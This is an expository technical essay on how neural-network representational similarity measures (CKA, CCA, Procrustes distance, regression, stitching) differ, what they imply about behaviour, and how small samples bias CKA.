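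### Eleven patterns, six scores

Suppose two layers, X and Y, have eleven neurons each. In both layers, the first neuron follows the same pattern s with amplitude 10. The other ten neurons follow patterns unique to their layer with amplitude 1, a₁ to a₁₀ in X and b₁ to b₁₀ in Y. All 21 patterns are centred, mutually perpendicular and of length 1 before scaling, which requires at least 22 probe inputs. The layers are therefore X = [10s, a₁, …, a₁₀] and Y = [10s, b₁, …, b₁₀].

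We can rotate each layer so that every neuron carries an equal share of s. Each neuron is then 3.02 times s plus a length-0.95 mixture of private patterns. The table gives the scores before and after this rotation.

| Measure | One neuron per pattern | After rotating both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| NBS (cosine of the angular Procrustes distance) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Variance explained by regression | 0.91 | 0.91 |
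| Mean CCA | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Soft matching score | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Maximum match similarity | 0.09 | 0 for ε below about 0.30, 1 above it |

The first four scores depend on XᵀY, the table of inner products between the neurons of the two layers. Before the rotation, its only nonzero entry is 10 × 10 = 100, so its singular values are 100 and ten zeros. CKA sums the squares of these values and divides by the size of the Gram matrices, 100² + 10, which gives 10,000/10,010. NBS sums the values themselves and divides by the total variance, 100 + 10, which gives 100/110. Regression also gives 100/110, because X can predict the 100 units of Y's variance that lie along s and none of the other 10.

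CCA first rescales every pattern to the same length. One canonical correlation is then 1 and the other ten are 0, so the mean is 1/11. Maximum match similarity is the fraction of neurons that have a match. Before the rotation, only two of the 22 neurons do, so it is also 1/11.

With a shared pattern of amplitude a and k private patterns of amplitude 1 in each layer, the scores are:

- CKA = a⁴ / (a⁴ + k)
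- NBS = a² / (a² + k)
- mean CCA = 1 / (1 + k)

CKA depends on the fourth power of the amplitude and NBS on the square, while CCA doesn't depend on it at all. Since variance is the square of amplitude, this agrees with the derivation in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024), where CKA depends quadratically on a component's variance and NBS linearly. PWCCA falls between NBS and CCA. If we take the private patterns as its remaining canonical directions, it equals a / (a + k), or 0.5 in the example.

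The powers matter most when a layer has many weak directions. With 1,000 private patterns instead of ten, CKA is still 0.91, but NBS falls to 0.09. CKA and Procrustes distance can therefore disagree about as much as CKA and CCA did with ten private patterns.

They also determine how much a score changes when the layers share another weak pattern. If a₁ and b₁ were the same pattern, the layers would share two patterns instead of one, and mean CCA would rise by 0.09, NBS by 0.009 and CKA by 0.0001. If the layers shared all eleven patterns, CKA would rise by only 0.001 in total.

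Cloos and colleagues observed this effect by optimising the scores directly. They adjusted random noise step by step to make it more similar to a reference dataset, and tracked how well it reproduced each of the reference's principal components. One reference, based on recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, had a strong and a weak component. The noise reproduced the weak component fairly early when they maximised the angular Procrustes score, but only after the score was already high when they maximised CKA. Taking the arccosine of CKA didn't help. With references whose two components had roughly equal variance, the noise came to reproduce both under every measure.

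### Why rotation changes the neuron counts

After the rotation, each neuron has a length of √10, or 3.16. The other layer can reconstruct the part along s but not the private part, whose length is 0.95, or about 30% of the neuron's length. This remainder is the same for all 22 neurons, so they all match when ε is above 0.30 and none match when it is below. The soft matching score rises to 0.91 because every neuron in one layer now correlates at 0.91 with every neuron in the other.

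Klabunde and colleagues describe maximum match similarity as invariant to invertible linear transformations, but even a rotation can change the score, as the example shows.

Someone who cares about individual neurons can defend this sensitivity, because before the rotation one could remove what the networks share by deleting a single neuron, whereas removing it afterwards would mean changing all eleven.

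### Which scores constrain each other?

The linear measures agree at the extremes. If linear CKA is 1, one centred layer is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so NBS, CCA, regression and maximum match similarity are also 1. If CKA is 0, every singular value of XᵀY is 0, and so are NBS, CCA and the regression score. Between these extremes, the guarantees are weaker and often hold in only one direction.

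A lemma in *Contravariance Theory* shows that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes distance. Let K and L be the Gram matrices of the two layers, rescaled to the same size, and let r be the number of nonzero eigenvalues of K − L. The argument has three steps:

1. The squared Procrustes distance is at most the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of K − L. In the example, K − L has ten eigenvalues of 1 and ten of −1, so this sum is 20.
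2. The sum is at most √r × ‖K − L‖. Here that is √20 × √20, which is again 20.
3. Because CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L, ‖K − L‖² equals 2‖L‖²(1 − CKA).

Together, these steps give

squared Procrustes distance ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)) × ‖L‖

The squared distance in the example is 110 + 110 − 2 × 100 = 20, the largest value the lemma allows, so NBS can't be below 0.91 here. The inequality from Harvey and colleagues, which uses only CKA and the number of directions, would allow any NBS from 0.30 upwards.

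The guarantee weakens as r grows. With 1,000 private patterns, K − L has 2,000 nonzero eigenvalues, and the lemma allows a squared distance of 2,000 out of a possible 2,200. So a CKA of 0.91 barely constrains the Procrustes distance here. The lemma also applies only to linear CKA.

A high NBS doesn't guarantee a high CKA either. Suppose two layers share 100 patterns of amplitude 1, and one of them also has a private pattern of amplitude 5. NBS is 0.89 because the private pattern holds a fifth of that layer's variance. CKA is 0.37 because it squares each pattern's variance, so the private pattern outweighs the 100 shared ones combined.

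Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once to see which combinations were possible. On one of their datasets, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. This is probably because a few components held most of the variance in the reference. To match the reference closely under rotation, a dataset has to reproduce those components, which also determine most of CKA. The result may not extend to layers whose variance is spread evenly over many directions.

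Regression is easier to relate to Procrustes distance. The best rotation combined with the best uniform scaling explains a share NBS² of the predicted layer's variance. Regression can use any linear map, including that one, so it explains at least as much. In the eleven-pattern example, NBS² is 0.83 and regression explains 0.91 of the variance. Together with the lemma, this bound means that a CKA near 1 also guarantees a good linear prediction.

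### When CKA gives the lowest score

The converse fails for regression, as *Contravariance Theory* shows with duplicated neurons. Suppose two neurons have centred activations that are perpendicular and equal in length. Network A has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, while network B has one of the first and M of the second. If each network divides each neuron's outgoing weights among its copies, both networks compute the same function.

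Each layer can predict the other perfectly, so the regression score is 1 in both directions. CCA over the two independent directions and maximum match similarity are also 1. But CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. With ten copies, CKA is 0.20 and NBS is 0.57. These scores are lower because duplicating a neuron increases the variance along its pattern, and that pattern differs between the two networks.

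In this example CKA gives the lowest score and CCA one of the highest, the reverse of their order in the eleven-pattern example, so neither measure is always the stricter one. CKA changes little when the layers differ in weak directions, but it drops when they distribute variance differently among the directions they share.

*Contravariance Theory* treats duplicate neurons and differences in scale as irrelevant to the task, and proposes removing them before computing CKA. In one version, each distinct kind of neuron gets equal weight, regardless of its scale or number of copies, which gives networks A and B a CKA of 1. Weighting the eleven patterns in the earlier example equally would lower their CKA from 0.999 to 0.09, the same value as mean CCA.

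The correction is reasonable if the only question is what a later layer could compute. But it discards differences in strength between directions, which affect how quickly gradient descent learns from each one and how well a signal stands out from noise. Anyone studying those effects has a reason to keep the uncorrected score.

### Do networks from different seeds learn the same thing?

The eleven-pattern example suggests how the findings of Wang and colleagues and those of Kornblith and colleagues could both be right. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions of highest variance were consistent across seeds. If the weaker directions differ, CKA will be high even though few or no neurons have close matches.

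The matching scores could be low because most neurons are private to one network, as before the rotation, or because every neuron mixes shared and private patterns, as after it. Raising ε distinguishes the two cases. In the first, maximum match similarity stays at 0.09 for every ε below 1, because the other layer can't reconstruct any part of a private neuron. In the second, it jumps to 1 when ε reaches about 0.30. Real layers probably contain some of both, so the score would rise more gradually.

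The two studies also tested different claims. Kornblith and colleagues tested only which layer in another network was the best match, and that layer could still have few matching neurons. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Confirming it would require computing both scores, and the variance along shared and private directions, for the same layers.

Ding and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they applied several measures to the same pairs of BERT models, which differed only in their seeds. In their test comparing seeds with layer depth, CKA passed, PWCCA failed, and Procrustes distance fell in between because it distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart. The seed seemed to matter more under measures that give more weight to weak directions.

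Their experiment on deleting principal components ranked the measures in the same order. Procrustes distance exceeded the usual distance between seeds after they had deleted about 85% of the components, later than PWCCA but earlier than CKA. We would expect both results if much of the difference between seeds lies in weak directions. In that case, whether the seeds learned the same representation depends on whether we count differences in those directions.

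### What each measure compares

The table compares the main measures on the choices that make them disagree. Klabunde and colleagues list the invariances of most of these measures and whether each is a metric, but the table's entry for maximum match similarity follows the example above instead of their description. "Rotation" includes reflection.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | What gets the most weight | True metric? | Needs a loss? | Question it answers |
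|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching score | Renumbering neurons, positive rescaling of each neuron | Every neuron equally | No, but the soft matching distance is | No | Do individual neurons have counterparts? |
| Maximum match similarity | Renumbering and rescaling neurons, remixing within a matching group | Every neuron equally | No | No | What share of the neurons belong to groups that can reconstruct each other? |
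| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | Every direction equally | No, but its arccosine is | No | How many directions do the layers share? |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear transformation of the predicting layer; rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted one | Directions with high variance in the predicted layer | No | No | How much of one layer can the other predict? |
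| NBS | Rotation, uniform scaling | Directions in proportion to variance | No, but its arccosine is | No | How closely can a rotation align the layers? |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Directions in proportion to squared variance | No, but its arccosine is | No | Do the strongest directions arrange the inputs alike? |
| Product of feature and gradient tables | Rotation, uniform scaling | Inputs with large activations and large gradients | No, but its arccosine is if the inputs are the same | Yes | Are inputs alike in both their activations and their effect on the loss? |
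| Metric similarity analysis | Rotation, bending without stretching, equal magnification in all directions | Directions whose stretching differs most between the layers | It is a pseudodistance | No, but it needs derivatives | Do the layers stretch small input changes in the same proportions? |
| Representation topology divergence | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | Differences in grouping that persist over a wide range of distances | No | No | Do the same inputs form connected groups? |

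The eleven-pattern example doesn't include enough information to compute the last three measures. For instance, the product of the feature and gradient tables would depend on whether the loss uses the shared pattern or the private ones.

### Contradictions and different questions

A CKA of 0.999 and a mean CCA of 0.09 are compatible because the layers share almost all of their high-variance structure but only one of their eleven directions. We can conclude from either score that the networks learned the same representation, or different ones, only after specifying which differences count.

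Some combinations of scores are impossible. If regression explains less than NBS² of the variance, or the Procrustes distance exceeds the lemma's limit, at least one of the calculations is wrong. A likely cause is centring the layers for one measure but not the other.

Other apparent disagreements arise because one name is used for several calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compares versions of CKA that differ in their kernel, their estimator of HSIC and the form of the final score. These versions gave different results on ten pairs of synthetic datasets. The form of the score alone can make a result hard to recognise. In the eleven-pattern example, CKA can appear as a similarity of 0.999 or an angle of 2.6 degrees. Procrustes distance can appear as a similarity of 0.91, an angle of 25 degrees, or a squared distance of 0.18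 after scaling both layers to size 1. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages to make such differences easier to trace.

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between inputs, whereas CKA compares inner products, but Kang and colleagues note that adding a centring step makes the two equivalent. If they give different results on the same data, the cause may be the centring or the choice of distance rather than a deeper property of the networks.

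Even with identical definitions, scores from different measures don't share a scale. Cloos and colleagues tested how similar synthetic data had to be to brain recordings before a decoder could extract from it 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one set of recordings, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. A Procrustes score of 0.6 can therefore indicate a closer match than a CKA score of 0.9.

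Ranking the networks avoids the problem of scale, but the rankings can still conflict. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. The measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the recordings, and about whether the networks did better than baselines made from altered versions of the recordings. *Contravariance Theory* cites correlations between measures across another collection of models: 0.73 between regression and representational similarity analysis, 0.67 between regression and CKA, and 0.64 between CKA and representational similarity analysis. The measures therefore tend to favour the same models, but not reliably enough to replace one another.

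Conflicting rankings may each be correct for the quantity being measured, but a researcher who has to name the most brain-like model must choose one measure, and mathematics alone doesn't determine which. CKA suits a hypothesis about the dominant pattern of activity, while a hypothesis about information in weak directions needs a measure that gives those directions more weight. If the researcher chooses the measure after seeing the rankings, they can choose which model comes first.

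## Does a high similarity score mean that two networks behave alike?

We have no correct answer for how similar two hidden layers are, so we can't check a score against one. But we can change a network in a way that measurably affects its behaviour and see whether the score changes too. Ding and colleagues did this in 2021, using two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect.

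Their first two tests, on random seeds and deleted principal components, each found a flaw in a popular measure. A new seed changed PWCCA more than a large change in depth did, so PWCCA wasn't specific. CKA wasn't sensitive enough to detect the deletions until 97% of a BERT layer's components were gone. Procrustes distance detected them once a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 70%, which was earlier than CKA but later than PWCCA.

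### Correlating distance with behaviour

Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter. To replace the intuitions with measurements, Ding and colleagues used a four-step procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Measure one behaviour for each, such as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on it (a probe).
3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, and compute every other one's distance from it and difference in accuracy.
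4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. It is 1 if they put the representations in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

They used the most accurate representation as the reference because two inaccurate ones can make different mistakes and so be far apart despite equal accuracy. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations from 30,480 comparisons. PWCCA has no values for the image networks, which had more neurons than there were probe inputs.

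| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
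| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance for its consistency. It never came last in the six language tests, while CKA and PWCCA each did at least once. Its average score was only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and CKA did about as well on images.

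The row on misleading sentence pairs concerns out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. The test used 100 BERT models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs whose sentences share many words but where the second doesn't follow from the first. Distances between the models' activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first test therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

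The correlations are highest where the layers differ most, such as when one is near the input and another is near the output. They were close to zero for image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these harder tests, which they offer as a challenge for future measures. Until a measure does well on them, a difference in score between two such classifiers is poor evidence that they differ in robustness.

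### Why deleting components barely changes CKA

Ding and colleagues attribute this weakness to CKA's dependence on squared variances, which lets a layer's strongest directions dominate the score. When a layer is compared with a copy that keeps only some of its components, NBS is the square root of the share of variance that remains, while CKA is the square root of the remaining share of the sum of squared variances. Suppose a layer has 768 components, as in the larger BERT models, with variances of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Keeping only the first 23 removes 97% of the components. The 23 that remain hold 52% of the variance, which gives an NBS of 0.72, but 97% of the sum of squared variances, which gives a CKA of 0.99. If a task depends on the other 745 components, removing them can make accuracy collapse while CKA hardly changes.

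Ding and colleagues think this may also explain why CKA did worst on the misleading sentence pairs. They suggest that CCA has the opposite problem of giving too much weight to weak components, which differ between seeds but tend to be shared across the layers of a single network.

### The ReSi benchmark

Comparing accuracy is a crude way to compare behaviour, since two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different images. The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues therefore adds a test based on individual outputs. The benchmark covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven graph, text and image datasets, and its current version includes SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

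Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with predictions, using networks that differ only in their training seed. One correlates the similarity of two networks with the difference in their accuracy, and the other with the difference in their outputs. Three more tests use networks that the researchers trained in different ways. They vary the share of random labels, add artificial shortcuts that give away the label, or vary how much they alter the training data to make the network robust. Networks trained in the same way should score as more similar than networks trained differently. The sixth test is the comparison of layers within a single network described earlier.

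The table shows some results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity measures how much two representations agree on each input's nearest neighbours. The values for outputs and layers are rank correlations. The values for the three tests based on training are areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and the expected score from random guessing is the share of pairs that belong to the same group.

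| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
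| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

No measure did best on all three types of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, was the best overall for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

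Data preparation mattered as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes Procrustes distance with and without first scaling both layers to the same overall size. For BERT trained on random labels, omitting the scaling raised the value from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that memorising labels changes the size of the activations. For the outputs of one graph network, omitting it lowered the correlation from 0.63 to −0.18.

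The correlations with behaviour are modest even for the best measures. They are also uncertain, because each is calculated from the 45 pairs of only ten networks, and every network appears in nine of those pairs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that models that behave identically could still differ internally, so a measure that rates them as different isn't necessarily wrong.

*From Layers to Networks* still uses ReSi, combined with a second benchmark called GRS. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead tests how well scores separate families of models, and finds that measures with stricter alignment separate them better. But it assumes that models from different families should score as different, which would penalise a measure for detecting something both families had learned.

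### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the first part of network A, pass the activations through a connecting layer, and feed the result into the remaining part of network B. Csiszárik and colleagues trained only the connecting layer, a linear map that mixes channels but not image positions. If the combined network performs about as well as B, then A's activations contain the information B needs for the task, in a form that a linear map can recover.

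The connecting layer was trained in two ways. Direct matching finds the map that best reproduces B's activations by least squares. Task-loss matching starts from that map and adjusts it until the combined network's outputs resemble B's. For ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, task-loss matching almost fully preserved B's accuracy at most layers. At the worst layer, right after the first convolution, the combined network still had 80% of B's accuracy. Direct matching did worse and destroyed performance at several layers.

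Csiszárik and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues, working independently in 2021, could even stitch a transformer to a residual network, so networks that learn the same task seem highly compatible. Failed stitches are harder to interpret because training the connecting layer can get stuck in a poor solution.

Stitching and CKA can disagree because a linear connecting layer can undo a stretch that lowers CKA. Stitching X = [2u, v] to Y = [u, 2v] would lose nothing, even though their CKA is only 0.47. In a related result, Csiszárik and colleagues found that training the connecting layer improved the combined network's performance but lowered the CKA between the layer's output and B's own activations. The share of B's variance that the output explained also fell, but this was inevitable because training started from the least-squares optimum. Good performance evidently didn't require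 the closest possible match to B's activations.

Csiszárik and colleagues cite work on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, where CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically. However, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment can bound the error after stitching, which would limit how far performance can diverge from similarity.

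Stitching accuracy can also depend on which network comes first. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the example of a layer's input and output. The input can always replace the output, because the layer computes one from the other, but the output may have lost information needed to recover the input. In their experiments, the two directions often gave quite different accuracies. They recommend stitching both ways and keeping the lower score.

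### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Even success in both directions doesn't show that two networks rely on the same information. Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained to use different visual cues can still be stitched together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) built on this finding in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The second network did barely better than chance on images without the pixel. Yet when they stitched its deep layers to the ordinary network and tested the stitched network on images with the pixel, the predictions agreed closely with the ordinary network's.

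The likely reason is that a classifier's deep activations already form one group per class. A connecting layer only has to move the "cat" group from one network to where the other network's cat group lies, whether the first network recognised the cat by its shape or by a pixel. Connecting layers could also use pixel cues that were absent from both networks' training data, so part of the combined network's success may come from the connecting layer.

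Athanasiadis and colleagues' remedy is to train the connecting layer on different inputs:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until network A's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for the image.
2. Train the connecting layer on these synthetic inputs, with network B's own response to them as the target.
3. Test the combined network on normal test images.

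If both networks ignore the same features, B responds to the synthetic input much as it does to the original image, and the connecting layer learns a useful map. If A relies on the pixel, the synthetic input may contain little else that B can use, in which case B's response is unrelated to the class and the connecting layer learns the wrong map. The method needs B's responses as the target, because using the true labels instead gave results much like those of ordinary stitching.

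With this change, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance. Agreement also declined in a plausible order as they stitched the ordinary network to itself, then to a copy with another seed, then to a network with self-supervised pretraining, and finally to the pixel network. They then re-examined an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small malicious changes to an image, are similar to ordinary ones. With the new method, they found differences between the two kinds, and the adversarially trained networks were the most similar to one another.

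A low score on this test doesn't prove that networks behave differently in use. The synthetic inputs start as noise, and two classifiers could disagree about them while agreeing on every photograph. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive standard of functional similarity to check their method against. They also tested only image classifiers.

### What a linear readout can decode

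Theory also links similarity scores to behaviour through linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a layer's neurons. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA is an average over such readouts.

Let z be a target with one value per probe input, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. We choose the weights that maximise the readout's overlap with z, with a penalty on large weights. For a centred layer with Gram matrix K, the best readout is then proportional to Kz. For a second network with Gram matrix L and the same target, it is proportional to Lz, so the inner product of the two readouts is proportional to zᵀKLz.

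If z is random, with uncorrelated values of variance 1, the average inner product is tr(KL). Dividing it by √(tr(K²) × tr(L²)), which comes from comparing each network with itself, gives linear CKA. If we penalise the size of the readout instead of the size of the weights, the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore also means choosing whether to penalise amplifying a weak signal.

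Two layers can have a high average similarity and still differ completely on some targets. Take the two layers that share a strong pattern s and have ten weak private patterns each. For the target s, both layers give the readout 100s. For the target a₁, the first gives a₁ and the second gives nothing. Stronger readouts count more in the average, so s dominates it and CKA is 0.999. Yet we could decode ten patterns perfectly from the first layer and not at all from the second. The high average therefore doesn't show that the networks will behave alike on a task that depends on one of those patterns.

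Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst possible targets, but these are less familiar as similarity scores. Random targets also differ from real tasks because they assign unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs of a cat, whereas any sensible label would be the same for both. Harvey and colleagues note that a different distribution of targets can relax the assumption that these values are unrelated.

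Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee about the average. If it is small, the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only when K − L has a low participation ratio, meaning that the two tables differ in effectively few directions. The earlier lemma on CKA and Procrustes distance has the same limitation.

### The same readouts from different neurons

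Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, object that we can learn little about how a network is organised from agreement about what we can decode. The rows of a representation matrix show how a layer arranges the inputs, and CKA compares these arrangements. The columns, treated as points, show how the neurons group by what they respond to. Bertram and colleagues call this cloud of points the encoding manifold.

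To change one without the other, they trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a second loss that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared a baseline network with 20 of these networks and 20 ordinary ones. CKA was 0.976 for both groups, and representational similarity analysis and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. But a score based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances among neurons in one network with those in the other, was 0.96 for the ordinary networks and 0.50 for those trained with the second loss.

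This insensitivity comes partly from CKA's definition, which ignores rotations even though they can completely change what individual neurons respond to. Accepting rotation as an allowed change means treating those differences as irrelevant.

The differences in behaviour are harder to dismiss. The networks with the extra loss had connections that were more specialised by digit, and on heavily blurred digits they averaged 28% accuracy, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks. The gap in accuracy is small, and the extra loss may have affected robustness in ways besides grouping the neurons. Even so, the CKA scores on clean digits did not indicate the gap.

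Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons brought most scores close to their maximum, and even random selections scored highly on CKA. Most scores were about the same whether the selected neurons came from all over the encoding manifold or from a few clusters. The exception was nearest-neighbour classifier accuracy, which fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one visual area. The correlation-based scores therefore did not reflect a loss of decodable information as well as a change in organisation.

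### From a score to a prediction about behaviour

If linear CKA is exactly 1, a connecting layer that only rotates, rescales and shifts A's activations can reproduce B's outputs on the probe inputs. A's own outputs may still differ from B's, because A's later layers may use the activations differently. The guarantee doesn't extend to a CKA of 0.999, as we can see from the private patterns.

More generally, Almudévar and Ortega point out that if two representations contain the same usable information about the input, each can support any task that the other can. The reverse is not true, because two networks can keep the same information about the task but discard different irrelevant details. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, stitching almost always preserved at least 95% of the accuracy when one layer could reconstruct the other nearly perfectly, and it often did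 so even when reconstruction was poor. Networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were also more interchangeable when they only had to distinguish 20 broader classes. All these comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none involved transformers.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that two networks behave differently. A low CKA score may only mean that the layers give different strengths to the same patterns, which a later layer can correct. A low score for the best linear prediction of one layer from the other is more informative because it rules out a linear correction, but the part that can't be predicted may still be irrelevant to the task.

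An intermediate similarity score can at most support a statistical prediction about behavior, and only where someone has tested it. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 23 language models by averaging CKA over all pairs of layers, and had the models play games together. In a game where one model gives a hint and the other guesses the word, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also produced less original stories and poems. The pattern held after controlling for model size and differences in performance. However, the 276 pairs include each model paired with itself, and the study doesn't establish that similar representations caused the cooperation.

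Comparing two networks' outputs is an easier and more reliable way to tell whether they give the same answers than comparing their hidden layers. Representational scores are more useful for differences that the available outputs don't reveal, as with the BERT models that did equally well on ordinary sentences. For those models, the best correlation with later failures was 0.57, which is high enough to suggest which models need further testing but not to replace the tests.

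## When does a score reflect the sample rather than the networks?

On the photographs of the cat, dog, car and truck, the layers X = [2u, v] and Y = [u, 2v] have a linear CKA of 0.47, which is no higher than we would expect by chance. If we shuffle Y's rows, so that the cat's activations in X may be paired with the truck's in Y, CKA averages 0.49 over all 24 possible orders. So although 0.47 looks like moderate similarity, four photographs are too few to distinguish these layers from unrelated ones.

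### Few inputs and many neurons

The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Each diagonal entry is an input's squared length, so it is positive in every network, while the other entries can have either sign. Suppose two unrelated layers with p₁ and p₂ neurons respond to n inputs with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. In the first layer's Gram matrix, the diagonal entries average p₁ and the others average 0. When we multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add up the results, the off-diagonal products tend to cancel, but the diagonal ones add up to about n × p₁ × p₂. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives

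CKA ≈ √(p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1)) × √(p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1))

Unrelated layers should score close to 0, and they do when there are many more inputs than neurons. They score close to 1 when there are many more neurons than inputs.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) used 1,024 inputs to compare a random matrix of 1,024 columns with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA, as calculated from the formula, rises from 0.07 for the narrowest matrix to 0.50 at equal width and 0.71 for the widest. It would approach 1 only if both matrices had many more columns than there were inputs. A debiased version of CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width.

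The debiased version leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match:

1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. From every other entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
3. Multiply the two adjusted tables entry by entry and add up the results.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of what each table gives with itself.

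In the centred layer, debiasing changes the cat's row of the Gram matrix from 5, 3, −3, −5 to 0, 4.67, −1.33, −3.33. In the stretched layer, the row becomes 0, −1.33, 4.67, −3.33. Multiplying these two debiased rows entry by entry and adding the products gives −1.33, while doing the same with either row and itself gives 34.67. The other photographs give the same totals, so debiased CKA is −1.33 / 34.67, or about −0.04. Debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1, and a small negative score means there's no evidence of similarity.

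The unbiased estimate of HSIC used in this version dates from 2007. Kornblith and colleagues added it to an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that later studies kept using the biased one. The unbiased estimate also helps when CKA has to be computed in small batches. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages HSIC over such batches because the activations of wide networks over a whole dataset may not fit in memory. With the unbiased estimate, the result converges to the same value whatever the batch size.

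Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with brain recordings. The main analysis used scans of three people viewing 720 images. Ordinary CKA was high even between the networks and random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the real recordings than for the same recordings with the images shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the real recordings. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers. It showed no similarity between the networks and magnetic recordings taken from outside the head.

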